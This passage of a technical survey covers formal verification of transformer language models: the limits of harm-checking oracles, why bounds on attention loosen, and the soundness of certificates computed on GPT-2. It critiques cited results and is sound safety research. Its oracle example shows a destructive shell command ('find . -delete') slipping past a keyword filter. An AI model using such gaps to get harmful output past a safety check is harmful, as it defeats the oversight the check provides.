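Bounds on probabilities are less sensitive to small changes in scores than claims about exact tokens are. If no score moves by more than $\eta$, the probability of each token changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$, and the probability of a response with $T$ tokens by at most $e^{2\eta T}$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 32 tokens, a proven bound on the probability of a bad response can be too low by a factor of at most 1.9. Greedy decoding has no comparable limit, since a tiny change in a score can flip one token and change the rest of the response.

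### What the oracle can test

Every claim above depends on an oracle, except the claims that a token or a response stays the same. Wadhwa and colleagues require the oracle to be deterministic and decidable, and to read only the finished response. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. A verifier therefore proves a statement about a substitute test for these properties.

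The toy oracle in their worked example shows how much the substitute can differ from the real concern. The request is for a command that lists files, and the oracle rejects any response that contains "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". The command "find . -delete" passes, although it deletes every file in the folder. If the oracle only searches for the letters, it also rejects the harmless command "echo information".

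More elaborate oracles make subtler mistakes, but the structure of the guarantee stays the same:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) \le P(B \mid x) + P(\text{harmful, but accepted by } \Phi \mid x).$$

A verifier bounds only the first term on the right. If it proves that this term is at most one in a million, but the oracle misses harmful responses with a total probability of 1%, then the model still produces harmful responses about 1% of the time. A trained classifier may detect harm more accurately than a list of words, but it is also a neural network with its own adversarial inputs. Nazeri and colleagues also allow human moderators as oracles. People probably recognise harm better than any current program, but two moderators can disagree about the same text, and then there is no fixed set $B$ to prove anything about.

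An oracle that takes only the response as input also misses harm that depends on the prompt. "Yes" is usually harmless, but it is a dangerous answer to "Can I mix bleach and ammonia?" A claim about one prompt can use an oracle with that prompt built in, but a claim about every prompt needs either an oracle that also takes the prompt as input or a list of responses that are unacceptable whatever the prompt. Emde and colleagues take the second approach. They cannot write down every forbidden response, so they use a finite dataset of examples, and the worst case they report is the worst case within that dataset.

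## Why bounds on attention become loose

Attention, the main obstacle for verifiers on the small vision transformers of the 2026 competition, combines information from different tokens. Inside the network, each token $j$ is a list of numbers $x_j$. Three matrices of trained weights turn that list into a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To compute the output at position $i$, the network compares the query there with the keys of the tokens it can read, converts the results into weights, and averages the values:

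$$s_j = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key, and the $s_j$ are internal attention scores, not the scores for the next token. Each such computation is called an attention head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, adds their outputs to $x_i$, and passes the result through an ordinary feed-forward network. Each layer also applies layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position.

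A verifier starts from bounds on the $x_j$. The steps that produce queries, keys and values are linear, so linear bounds pass through them without loss. The verifier can only approximately enclose the query-key product, the softmax, the product of attention weights and values, and layer normalisation.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

Splitting an undecided ReLU leaves two cases that are each exactly linear. The graph of the product $xy$, however, is a saddle that curves over every region, however small, so splitting the ranges of $x$ and $y$ shrinks the error of a linear bound but never removes it.

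Linear arithmetic cannot express the exponentials and divisions in softmax and layer normalisation. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies the effects of edits to a trained network, therefore uses an exact solver only for ReLU networks and uses bound propagation for a transformer with softmax. On a toy ReLU network, bound propagation found the same certified radius as the solver. For the transformer there was no exact answer, so the bounds could be compared only with the results of attacks.

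For example, suppose $q = 1 + d$ and $k = 1 - d$, with $d$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The true product is $1 - d^2$, which lies in $[0.75, 1]$. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that both factors lie in $[0.5, 1.5]$, so it gives $[0.25, 2.25]$, which is eight times as wide as the true range. Reaching the upper end would require $d$ to be both $0.5$ and $-0.5$.

Planes do better. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound. The other corners of the rectangle work the same way, so there are two lower planes and two upper ones, including

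$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

In the example, the lower plane is $0.5q + 0.5k - 0.25$. The $d$ terms cancel, which gives an exact lower bound of 0.75. The two upper planes become $1.25 + d$ and $1.25 - d$, so each alone gives an upper bound of 1.75. The average of the two planes is 1.25 for every $d$, which is a tighter bound but still above the true maximum of 1.

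The distance between $xy$ and the first lower plane is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$, so the error is at most the product of the widths of the two ranges, and it is zero when either factor is known exactly. A feed-forward network never multiplies two uncertain numbers, because one factor is always a fixed weight.

An attention score is a sum of $d_k$ such products, and the errors in their bounds add up. Suppose the query is $(1+d,\, d)$ and the key is $(1-d,\, d)$, with $d$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The dot product is $(1 - d^2) + d^2$, which is always 1. The exact ranges of the two products are $[0.75, 1]$ and $[0, 0.25]$, but adding them gives an upper bound of 1.25, because the first product peaks at $d = 0$ and the second at $d = \pm 0.5$. Bounding each product with a line can't give a tighter result. At $d = 0$, any line above $1 - d^2$ is at least 1 and any line above $d^2$ is at least 0.25, so their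 sum is at least 1.25.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A method that relaxes one operation at a time finds the worst case for each curved term separately and adds them up, but the true error depends on a single worst case shared by all the operations. The result covers linear bound propagation with any choice of slopes.

### Softmax and layer normalisation

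Softmax magnifies uncertainty in the scores because it exponentiates them. Suppose each query and key has 64 entries, all between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic places the score between 6.5 and 9.7, so $e^{s_j}$ can vary by a factor of about 25, although no entry is uncertain by more than about 10%.

The weights also depend on one another. If two tokens each have a score anywhere in $[-1, 1]$ and a value of 1, the output is always 1 because the weights sum to 1. But each weight can lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88, so a verifier that bounds the two weights separately and then adds the bounds gets an output range of about $[0.24, 1.76]$.

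Bounding the numerator and denominator separately is worse still, because it allows each weight to lie anywhere between 0.07 and 3.69, even though no weight can exceed 1. Dividing both by the numerator avoids this, because the resulting formula, $a_1 = 1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$, depends on the uncertain scores only through their difference. Whether a proof succeeds can therefore depend on which of two algebraically identical formulas is used.

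Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ numbers at a position and divides by their standard deviation. A trained gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ then adjust each entry:

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m (x_m - \mu)^2 + \epsilon_0}}, \qquad \text{output}_k = \gamma_k z_k + \beta_k,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A verifier has to bound squares, a square root, a reciprocal and then another product of two uncertain numbers. Many transformer verifiers avoid the problem by analysing models that leave out the division. Such models classify about as accurately, but a certificate for one of them does not apply to a standard transformer.

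Normalisation also helps verifiers by limiting how large each $z_k$ can be. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon_0$, the $z_k$ always sum to 0 and their squares sum to $d$. If one entry equals $t$, the others sum to $-t$, so their squares sum to at least $t^2/(d-1)$, and therefore $|t| \le \sqrt{d-1}$. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit to cap the width of the bounds at every layer, regardless of perturbation size or network depth. With $d = 256$, the cap allows each $z_k$ to range from about $-16$ to 16, while a typical entry has size 1. The cap keeps errors from growing without limit, but bounds that wide will rarely prove anything on their own.

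### The first verifiers for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended CROWN to build the first verifier for this architecture. The verifier bounds each product with one plane above and one below, and each exponential and reciprocal with a chord above and a tangent below. The tangent under the exponential must stay positive over the whole range of scores, because otherwise the lower bound on softmax's denominator could reach zero, and the denominator's reciprocal would have no upper bound.

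CROWN's backward pass takes a lot of computation in a transformer because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues therefore carry linear bounds forwards through attention and work backwards elsewhere. On reduced-size models, this cut the running time from 140–180 seconds to about 25, with almost no loss of precision.

The models classify reviews as positive or negative. The specification lets the vector that represents one word move within a certain distance of its original position, and requires the label to stay the same. The verifier searches for the largest distance at which the proof succeeds, called the certified radius. Most points within that distance correspond to no word, so the certified region may contain no synonyms of the original word.

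DeepT, a verifier from 2021, replaces linear bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope represents every number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables that each lie between $-1$ and 1, so it records that two numbers depend on the same input. DeepT also requires attention weights to sum to 1, which fixes the loose bound in the example with two equal values.

Later papers give conflicting accounts of how DeepT compares with the 2020 method. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as more precise but slower. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as faster but no more precise. Both may be right, since the 2020 method has a fast mixed version and a slow, fully backward one, and the two papers seem to refer to different versions.

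Other researchers worked on softmax itself. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) bound it with curves instead of planes and prove that the curves are tighter than the earlier linear bounds. *GaLileo* uses planes but computes each one from all the scores together, without breaking softmax into exponentials and a reciprocal. Its certified radii are up to 3.24 times those of the 2020 method, with similar running time.

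### An exact answer for softmax

All of these methods bound softmax first and only then apply the bounds to whatever the rest of the network does with the attention weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reverses the order. By the time a verifier reaches softmax, it has an interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for each of the $K$ scores and a coefficient $c_j$ for each attention weight $a_j$. The coefficient measures how much attending to token $j$ raises or lowers the quantity in the specification. The proof needs the minimum of $\sum_j c_j a_j$ over the box of scores, which can be computed exactly.

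Writing $y_j = e^{s_j}$ turns the objective into a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Hold every $y_j$ fixed except $y_i$. The ratio is then $(c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D)$, where $A$ and $D$ collect the fixed terms, and its derivative is

$$\frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

The numerator does not contain $y_i$, so the derivative never changes sign. The ratio therefore rises, falls or stays constant over the whole range of $y_i$, and moving $y_i$ to one end of that range never increases the ratio. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leads to a minimum at a corner of the box, where every score is at its lower or upper limit.

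A box of $K$ scores has $2^K$ corners, too many to try. Let $\rho$ be the minimum of $R$ over the box. Multiplying $R \ge \rho$ by the positive denominator shows that $\sum_j (c_j - \rho) y_j$ is nonnegative throughout the box and zero where $R$ reaches its minimum. A point that minimises $R$ therefore also minimises this sum, and each term of the sum can be minimised separately. A term is smallest with its score at the upper limit if $c_j$ is below $\rho$, and at the lower limit if $c_j$ is above $\rho$. If $c_j$ equals $\rho$, either limit will do. When the tokens are sorted by $c_j$ in increasing order, the scores at their upper limits come first and those at their lower limits follow. Only the position of the switch is unknown, so there are $K + 1$ candidates.

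With three scores in $[-1, 1]$ and coefficients 0, 1 and 3, the four candidates give 1.33, 0.43, 0.66 and 1.33, so the exact minimum is 0.43. Bounding the three weights separately gives a looser lower bound of 0.25.

This improvement has a large effect on small image models. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained a network with one attention layer to tell handwritten zeros from ones, cutting each picture into 16 patches that serve as tokens. Every pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified pictures, and the version with exact softmax bounds certified 77.8%.

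On small synthetic attention blocks, the method took between 0.03 and 0.07 seconds per instance. In one setting it certified 12 of 24 instances, while branch-and-bound certified 7 with up to 600 seconds for each. On a block with several heads and a residual connection, however, α-CROWN certified 41.0% and the new method 33.7%, because optimised slopes helped more there than an exact softmax.

### What score intervals leave out

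Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the coefficients and score intervals alone. Their bound is the true minimum over the box, so any higher lower bound would be false at the corner where the minimum occurs. But the scores that real inputs produce may fill only a small part of the box.

Some of the missing information is how a token's score relates to its value. Suppose one token has score $x$ and value $-x$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and another has score 0 and value 0. The first token gets a large weight only when its value is negative, so the output never exceeds 0.27. A verifier that treats weight and value as independent multiplies the largest weight, 0.73, by the largest value, 1, and gets an upper bound of 0.73.

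Scores can also depend on one another. For example, a change to the query can raise one score and lower another. The method minimises each query position separately, so it can combine worst cases that no single input produces. In a tiny test with one query position, the remaining gap was 0.205. Loose bounds on the values accounted for 0.157 of this, and treating scores as independent accounted for the rest.

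Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi name softmax attention as the reason transformers are harder to verify than feed-forward networks. Ataei argues that softmax is easy and that the hardness comes from multiplying an uncertain query by the keys. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's own method supports Ataei's view, since it uses $K + 1$ candidates to solve the softmax problem exactly in little more than the time it takes to sort a list. Removing the loose softmax bounds in existing verifiers helped, but the product of query and keys would remain hard even if softmax were handled perfectly.

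Fixing the query shows why it matters. If each of the other tokens then varies independently, the output can exceed a number $r$ only if $\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j - r)$ is positive for some input. Each term depends on a single token, so a program can maximise the terms one by one and adjust $r$ until the maxima sum to zero. This gives the exact worst case in polynomial time when the tokens vary in boxes or ellipsoids.

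An uncertain query appears in every term, so the terms can no longer be treated separately. Ataei proves that finding the worst case over boxes is then NP-hard, even with only two tokens. Once the scores can vary by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is hard.

If each token comes from a finite list of substitutes, as in realistic changes to text, the problem is easy again for a single attention head that reads those tokens directly. A program can try every listed query and solve the fixed-query problem each time. This becomes impractical from the second layer onwards, because the vector at each position depends on the whole combination of words, and a list of all combinations would be exponentially long.

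For the general case, Ataei proposes a relaxation that keeps scores and values together in one optimisation problem. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the radius. Ataei applied the method to the attention heads of GPT-2.

### Adjustable planes for products

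The planes that Shi and colleagues chose for $xy$ have the smallest average distance from the saddle. Huang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong goal, because a proof depends on the error at the input where the margin is smallest. They also show that the two upper planes have the same average error, and so does every mixture of them. The verifier can therefore choose the mixing proportion separately for each product by gradient ascent on the final bound, much as α-CROWN chooses its slopes. In the example with $q = 1 + d$ and $k = 1 - d$, an equal mixture lowers the upper bound from 1.75 to 1.25.

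Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the same mixtures by another route. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two upper planes, the lower of the two is a tighter bound than either, and a ReLU can express it:

$$\min(P_1, P_2) = P_1 - \text{ReLU}(P_1 - P_2).$$

Replacing this ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives $(1 - \alpha) P_1 + \alpha P_2$. One version of the tool BuFFeT sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a simple rule, and the other optimises $\alpha$.

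Writing the bound with a ReLU also makes branching possible again, since a verifier could split on the sign of $P_1 - P_2$ as it does for an ordinary neuron. Liu and colleagues do not do this, and the benefit would be limited. In the example, splitting this way recovers the bound $1.25 - |d|$, whose maximum is still 1.25. Splitting the range of $d$ at 0 works better. For $d \ge 0$, the query lies in $[1, 1.5]$ and the key in $[0.5, 1]$, and one of the new upper planes is $q + k - 1$, which equals 1. The other half gives the same bound, so a single split makes the result exact. Splitting ReLUs never removes the curvature of the product, so a branch-and-bound method for attention has to divide the ranges of the factors.

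The following table compares the set-ups and results. Only Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report certified rates, meaning the share of sentences a verifier can certify at a given distance. The other papers report certified radii, which measure how far one word's vector can move.

| Method | Network | Task | Uncertain input | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers, 4 heads, width 256 | sentiment of Yelp reviews | one word's vector | mean radius 0.072 | about 25 s on networks a quarter as wide |
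| Huang and colleagues | same size, newly trained | sentiment of Yelp reviews | one word's vector | mean radius 0.142, against 0.130 with the 2020 planes | up to 100 s per radius tried, against 21 s |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, 8 heads, width 512 | sentiment of film reviews | one word's vector | radius up to 3.6 times that of the 2020 method | 974 s on average, against 11 s |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | 1 block, 4 heads, width 32 | pictures of clothing, 10 classes | every pixel, by up to 0.02 | 14.0% certified, against 5.6% for CROWN | 1.1 s per picture on a similar digit network, against 0.1 s |

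Adjustable planes help most in deep networks. With one layer, BuFFeT certified about the same radii as the 2020 method on film reviews. The only established pretrained model in these experiments was TinyBERT, a compact language encoder with four layers. On TinyBERT, BuFFeT certified radii up to 2.7 times as large as the 2020 method did, but the average time rose from 4 seconds to 281.

### Depth, length and the number of classes

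Each layer's bounds inherit the error in the previous layer's bounds. Shi and colleagues compared interval bounds and linear bounds on Yelp models with one, two and three layers. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the label.

| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to nearest word that changes the label |
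|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column is an upper limit on the true radius, and it hardly changes with depth. As depth increases, the linear certificate falls from 48% of that limit to 7%, and the interval certificate shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. Some of this decline may not be looseness, because deeper models could be more sensitive to vectors that match no word. On film reviews, the linear bounds stayed closer to the limit, falling from 69% of it to 29%.

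Depth also spreads uncertainty to other positions. If one word is uncertain, the inputs to the first layer are uncertain only at that word's position, and most products still have a factor that is known exactly. But the layer's output is uncertain at every position that attends to the word. Huang and colleagues observe that all positions in their models are uncertain from the second layer on. In an autoregressive model, the uncertainty spreads only to later positions, because earlier ones cannot attend to the word, but it always reaches the position that predicts the next token.

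In the 2020 experiments, the average radii were about half as large with two uncertain words as with one, though the two sets of sentences differed in length. Huang and colleagues did not test more than three uncertain words because the radii would have been too small to compare methods. Allowing larger changes to the input also loosens the bounds, and beyond a certain point they loosen rapidly. For the network that tells zeros from ones, CROWN's average lower bound on the margin was 1.9 when pixels could change by 0.02, $-8.3$ at 0.03 and $-74.5$ at 0.05.

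The effect of sequence length is harder to isolate. On synthetic attention problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18.0% of instances with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Their figures suggest that the rate fell mostly because the claims themselves became almost false. From 4 tokens to 128, the gap between the certified bound and the best attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54, while the average margin that survived the attack fell from 0.25 to 0.01. In the trained digit networks, cutting the picture into 49 patches instead of 16 raised the certified rate from 77.8% to 92.5%. Longer inputs therefore don't always weaken certificates, even though the verifier has to bound more scores, each with its own worst case.

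A language model also has far more classes than any of these networks. The sentiment models have two labels, so a proof compares one pair of scores. With ten digits, it compares nine pairs, and certification fails if any one comparison fails. When pixels could change by 0.02, the certified rate for 16-patch networks was 91.6% with two digits and 12.9% with all ten. Zero and one are unusually easy to tell apart, so the number of classes explains only part of that drop.

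For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a verifier needs 49,999 comparisons at every step of a response. The most precise bounds require a separate pass through the network for each rival token, since the coefficients $c_j$ depend on which two scores are being compared. The hybrid verifier in the last row of the first table took 1.1 seconds for nine rivals. If its running time grew in proportion, one token would take about 1.7 hours and a response of 100 tokens about a week. Much of the computation could be shared, though, and a bound that is quick to compute would eliminate most of the vocabulary at once. The verifier would then run the separate passes for tokens whose scores are close to the top one, such as near-synonyms and alternative spellings, where the margin is small and a loose bound is most likely to fail.

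## Certificates computed on GPT-2

Most of the transformers discussed so far were small classifiers. In 2026, several researchers applied similar methods to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters in 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and GPT-2 medium has 355 million in 24 layers. Both are tiny by current standards, but they generate text with ordinary softmax attention, full layer normalisation and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

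Most of the certificates describe what happens inside the model, such as which token an attention head attends to most. One experiment covers the model's next-token prediction, and none covers a whole response.

### Polynomials instead of straight lines

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses sets called constrained polynomial zonotopes. Like DeepT's zonotopes, they build every number from shared variables $\alpha_k$ in $[-1, 1]$, but they also allow powers and products of these variables, and equations that the variables must satisfy:

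$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)\, g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{R_{kj}}\Big)\, A_j = b.$$

The exponents $E_{ki}$ and $R_{kj}$ are whole numbers. The equations record facts such as that attention weights sum to 1.

The product of two polynomials is a polynomial, so the query-key product adds no approximation error. For the earlier query $(1+d,\, d)$ and key $(1-d,\, d)$, with $d = \alpha/2$, the two products are $1 - \alpha^2/4$ and $\alpha^2/4$. They sum to exactly 1, whereas no line-by-line bound can be lower than 1.25.

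Finding the maximum of the resulting polynomial is still hard, so the method bounds each term separately. For $\alpha - \alpha^2$ this gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is $\tfrac14$.

To prove that a head keeps attending most to the same token $j^*$, it is enough to show that the score difference $s_j - s_{j^*}$ is negative for every other token $j$. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the proof doesn't need to bound it. However, GPT-2 normalises its activations before it computes queries and keys, and normalisation is not a polynomial. The method therefore adds an interval to cover the resulting error, and only the steps after normalisation are exact.

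### Linearising the lower layers once

Carrying these polynomials through successive layers works badly. Multiplying a polynomial with $h_1$ terms by one with $h_2$ terms gives up to $h_1 h_2$ terms, so the verifier has to merge most of them into plain intervals, which lose the dependence between numbers. On a four-layer toy transformer, this approach certified 12.5% of attention queries in the third layer and none in the fourth.

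The alternative treats all the layers below the one of interest as a single function $f$ and linearises it once, at the original text $x_0$:

$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + J\delta + r(\delta).$$

The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $f$, and $r$ is the error of the linear approximation. For a text of eight tokens in GPT-2 small, $J$ has 6,144 columns. The method keeps the 128 largest columns and moves the rest into $r$, which has one variable per token. Each token then has 129 uncertain terms, regardless of the number of earlier layers. On the third layer of the toy network, the certified share rose from 12.5% to 95%.

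The table shows how often the method certified that a head's top token stays the same when every number in every token's embedding can change by up to the radius. A query is one head at one position in one text. The attack column gives the share of queries for which a search found no counterexample, so a sound method cannot certify a larger share.

| Model | Layer | Radius | Texts | Certified | Intervals | CROWN | Left by attack |
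|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1st | 0.001 | 5 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 2nd | 0.001 | 5 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 3rd | 0.001 | 1 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 2nd | 0.0005 | 3 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 2nd | 0.001 | 3 | 13.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 83.1% |

The gap between 47.9% and 0.2% overstates the new method's advantage, because the CROWN column uses the unoptimised forward version from 2020, which bounds each of the 64 products in a score separately and misses their cancellations. Intervals applied to the whole score did better. On GPT-2 medium, one eight-token text took about 45 minutes, and that covered only attention in the second of 24 layers.

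These certificates can still be informative about how a model works. Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. At radius 0.001, on 60 prompts with a repeated name, the method certified the behaviour of one head in 95% of cases and the behaviour of the other in none. Part of this difference was present without any perturbation, since the second head attended to the repeated name in only 36 of the 60 prompts.

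### The next token

The end-to-end experiment asks whether GPT-2 small keeps the same most probable next token. Computing derivatives for all 50,257 scores would take too long, so the method linearises only the 20 highest. The score of any other token $v$ is the product of the model's final vector $h$ with that token's embedding $w_v$, so it can change by at most

$$\lVert w_v \rVert \cdot \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert.$$

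Out of 50 prompts, the method certified 49 at radius 0.0005, 46 at 0.001 and 20 at 0.002. The attack found no counterexample for 50, 48 and 45 prompts at those radii. The paper's main table lists 90% for the largest radius instead of 40%, but that figure covers only the comparison among the top 20 tokens. It is also inferred, on the assumption that the 25 prompts with neither a certificate nor a counterexample failed only because of the bound on the remaining tokens.

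Each certificate covers one token after one prompt. If certification succeeded independently 92% of the time at each step, only 19% of 20-token responses would have every token certified.

### How small a radius of 0.001 is

To put the radius in context, the researchers measured distances between the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a small language encoder that they also tested. The two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the smallest distance and 1 to 2% of the median. They did not measure these distances for GPT-2, whose embeddings may be spaced differently.

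Under this calibration, the certificate covers no word substitutions. The box around a prompt contains only one real text, the original, and running the model once already gives the output for that text. The certificate adds information only about what someone could do by altering the embeddings directly, or about how stable the computation is.

Covering real words takes much larger sets. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also builds sets around five paraphrases of a sentence. These sets are up to 3,500 times as wide as the box, but the paper certifies only first-layer attention in BERT-tiny over them.

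*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies small networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model in a more readable form, and proves bounds on how far the imitation can deviate from the layer. To build the input boxes for these proofs, Ladner and Althoff run synonym versions of a sentence through GPT-2 and enclose the results at each layer. They treat each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. A proof for the whole model would require each layer's output box to fit inside the next layer's input box. At layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small.

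Verifying GPT-2 is difficult partly because the bounds are looser and partly because the claim to be proved is sometimes false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. No sound verifier can prove that the next token stays the same for those prompts.

### Whether the guarantee holds

The linearisation is sound only if the method really bounds the error $r$. For each output $i$ of the lower layers, a valid bound is

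$$|r_i(\delta)| \le \epsilon \, \max_z \lVert \nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_i(x_0) \rVert_1,$$

where $z$ ranges over the whole box. The method doesn't compute this maximum. It evaluates the gradient at 30 random points, takes the largest change it finds, and inflates it by a safety factor. In the next-token experiment it also estimates the movement of $h$ from 20 random points and doubles the result.

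Sampling random points is a poor way to find a maximum in 6,144 dimensions. For example, a sum of 6,144 terms, each equal to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, can reach $6{,}144\,\epsilon$. With random signs, its typical size is about $78\,\epsilon$, and 30 samples will rarely include a value above $250\,\epsilon$. Sampling GPT-2's gradients may not miss the maximum by this much, but nothing in the method rules it out.

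A safety factor of 1.5 proved too small in the next-token experiment, where an attack changed the token in two certified cases. The researchers raised the factor to 2, and attacks no longer contradicted any certificate on the 50 prompts at three radii. But they chose the new factor using these same prompts and attacks, so this result is weak evidence that it is large enough. Raising the factor also reduced the share of prompts certified at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

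A proved bound on the error exists, but on the toy network it was 75 to 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimate. In one case it allowed an error of 125 in values that normalisation keeps below about 2.6 before the trained gain is applied, which makes the bound vacuous.

The true error could lie between this larger bound and the smaller value used for the reported rates, so all the results beyond the first layer, including those for the next token, are estimates. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that its results remain sound because the larger bound is always available, but the reported rates don't use it. The results aren't statistical certificates either, because the sampling has no stated confidence level.

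First-layer attention needs no linearisation, but some of the certificates reported for it conflict with attack results. One test checks whether the originally preferred token keeps at least 20% of a head's attention. For GPT-2 small at radius 0.005, the paper reports certificates for 85.4% of 480 queries, but the property held under attack for only 44.8%. If both figures describe the same queries, at least 195 certificates are false. The paper attributes the gap to the strength of the attack, but a successful attack on a certified query refutes the certificate. The top-token results on GPT-2 show no such conflict.

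### Conic certificates for single heads

Ataei certifies a smaller part of the network, one attention head at a time, with a much better justified bound. The certificate is an upper bound on the head's output in one chosen direction when the tokens the head reads vary within balls.

The difficulty is that the output contains products, of query changes with key changes and of attention weights with value changes. Let $\xi$ be a list of all the token changes and attention weights. The relaxation introduces a matrix $Y$ to stand for all the pairwise products:

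$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \\ \xi & Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a real input, $Y = \xi\xi^\top$. The relaxation requires only that $X$ has no negative eigenvalues and that its entries stay within known limits. The scores and output are then linear in $X$, so the problem is a conic program, a type of convex optimisation that standard solvers handle well. Because $Y$ links each attention weight to the change in its own token, the relaxation can rule out cases where a token has its highest weight and highest value at once. On a family of two-token examples where a token's value falls as its score rises, the relaxation returned the exact worst case.

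Each softmax weight is $a_j = e^{t_j}$, where $t_j = s_j - \log \sum_l e^{s_l}$. The relaxation keeps $a_j$ between this exponential and its chord. If $t_j$ varies over a range of width $w$, the chord exceeds the exponential by at most $w^2/8$ times the largest possible weight. Since $w$ is roughly proportional to the size of the perturbation, this error shrinks quadratically as the perturbation gets smaller.

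Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five prompts. Each token's vector could move by a given fraction of its length (norm), measured after layer normalisation. The overestimate in the table is the distance between the certificate and the worst output that a search found, as a share of the output's possible range.

| Change, share of token's norm | Median width $w$ | Median overestimate | Cases with overestimate of at most 10% |
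|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 0.48 | 1.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.21 | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 2.65 | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 5.24 | 21.2% | 24% |

The last two rows also include longer contexts. The width $w$ is about 250 times the relative change, so it reaches 1 when tokens move by about 0.4% of their norm. At that point an attention weight can vary by a factor of 2.7. At 1% the typical factor is 14, and at 2% it is nearly 190. The certificate is still valid at these larger changes, but several tokens can now receive much of the head's attention, and the chord is no longer close to the exponential.

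Solvers return approximate answers, which can also make a certificate false. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, 230 of 60,154 cases had a solver value below an output that some input actually produced. Ataei therefore computes a separate upper bound that holds even if the solver has not fully converged, and adds an allowance for rounding. He acknowledges that the allowance is generous but not rigorously proved. The unproved allowance leaves a far smaller gap than a sampled error term does.

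The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN's in all 5,760 comparisons. When the query could vary, CROWN's overestimate was typically 8 times as large at 0.1% and 22 times as large at 1%. But CROWN took about 0.02 seconds or less per head, while the conic certificate took a median of 22 seconds per head on five tokens and 382 seconds on 13. Running all 144 heads one after another on 13 tokens, with a single output direction per head, would take about 15 hours.

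Extending such certificates through several layers requires a sound bound on the linearisation error, which *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* estimates by sampling. Ataei examined how well CROWN bounds this error for single GPT-2 layers when one token changes by at most 0.2% of its norm. He predicted that CROWN would overestimate the error by a median factor of 140, and at the smaller radii its actual bounds were even looser than predicted. Using these bounds instead of the sampled estimate would close the gap in the proof, but the error term would be so large that few certificates would probably still hold.

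## Recurrent models and contexts of unlimited length

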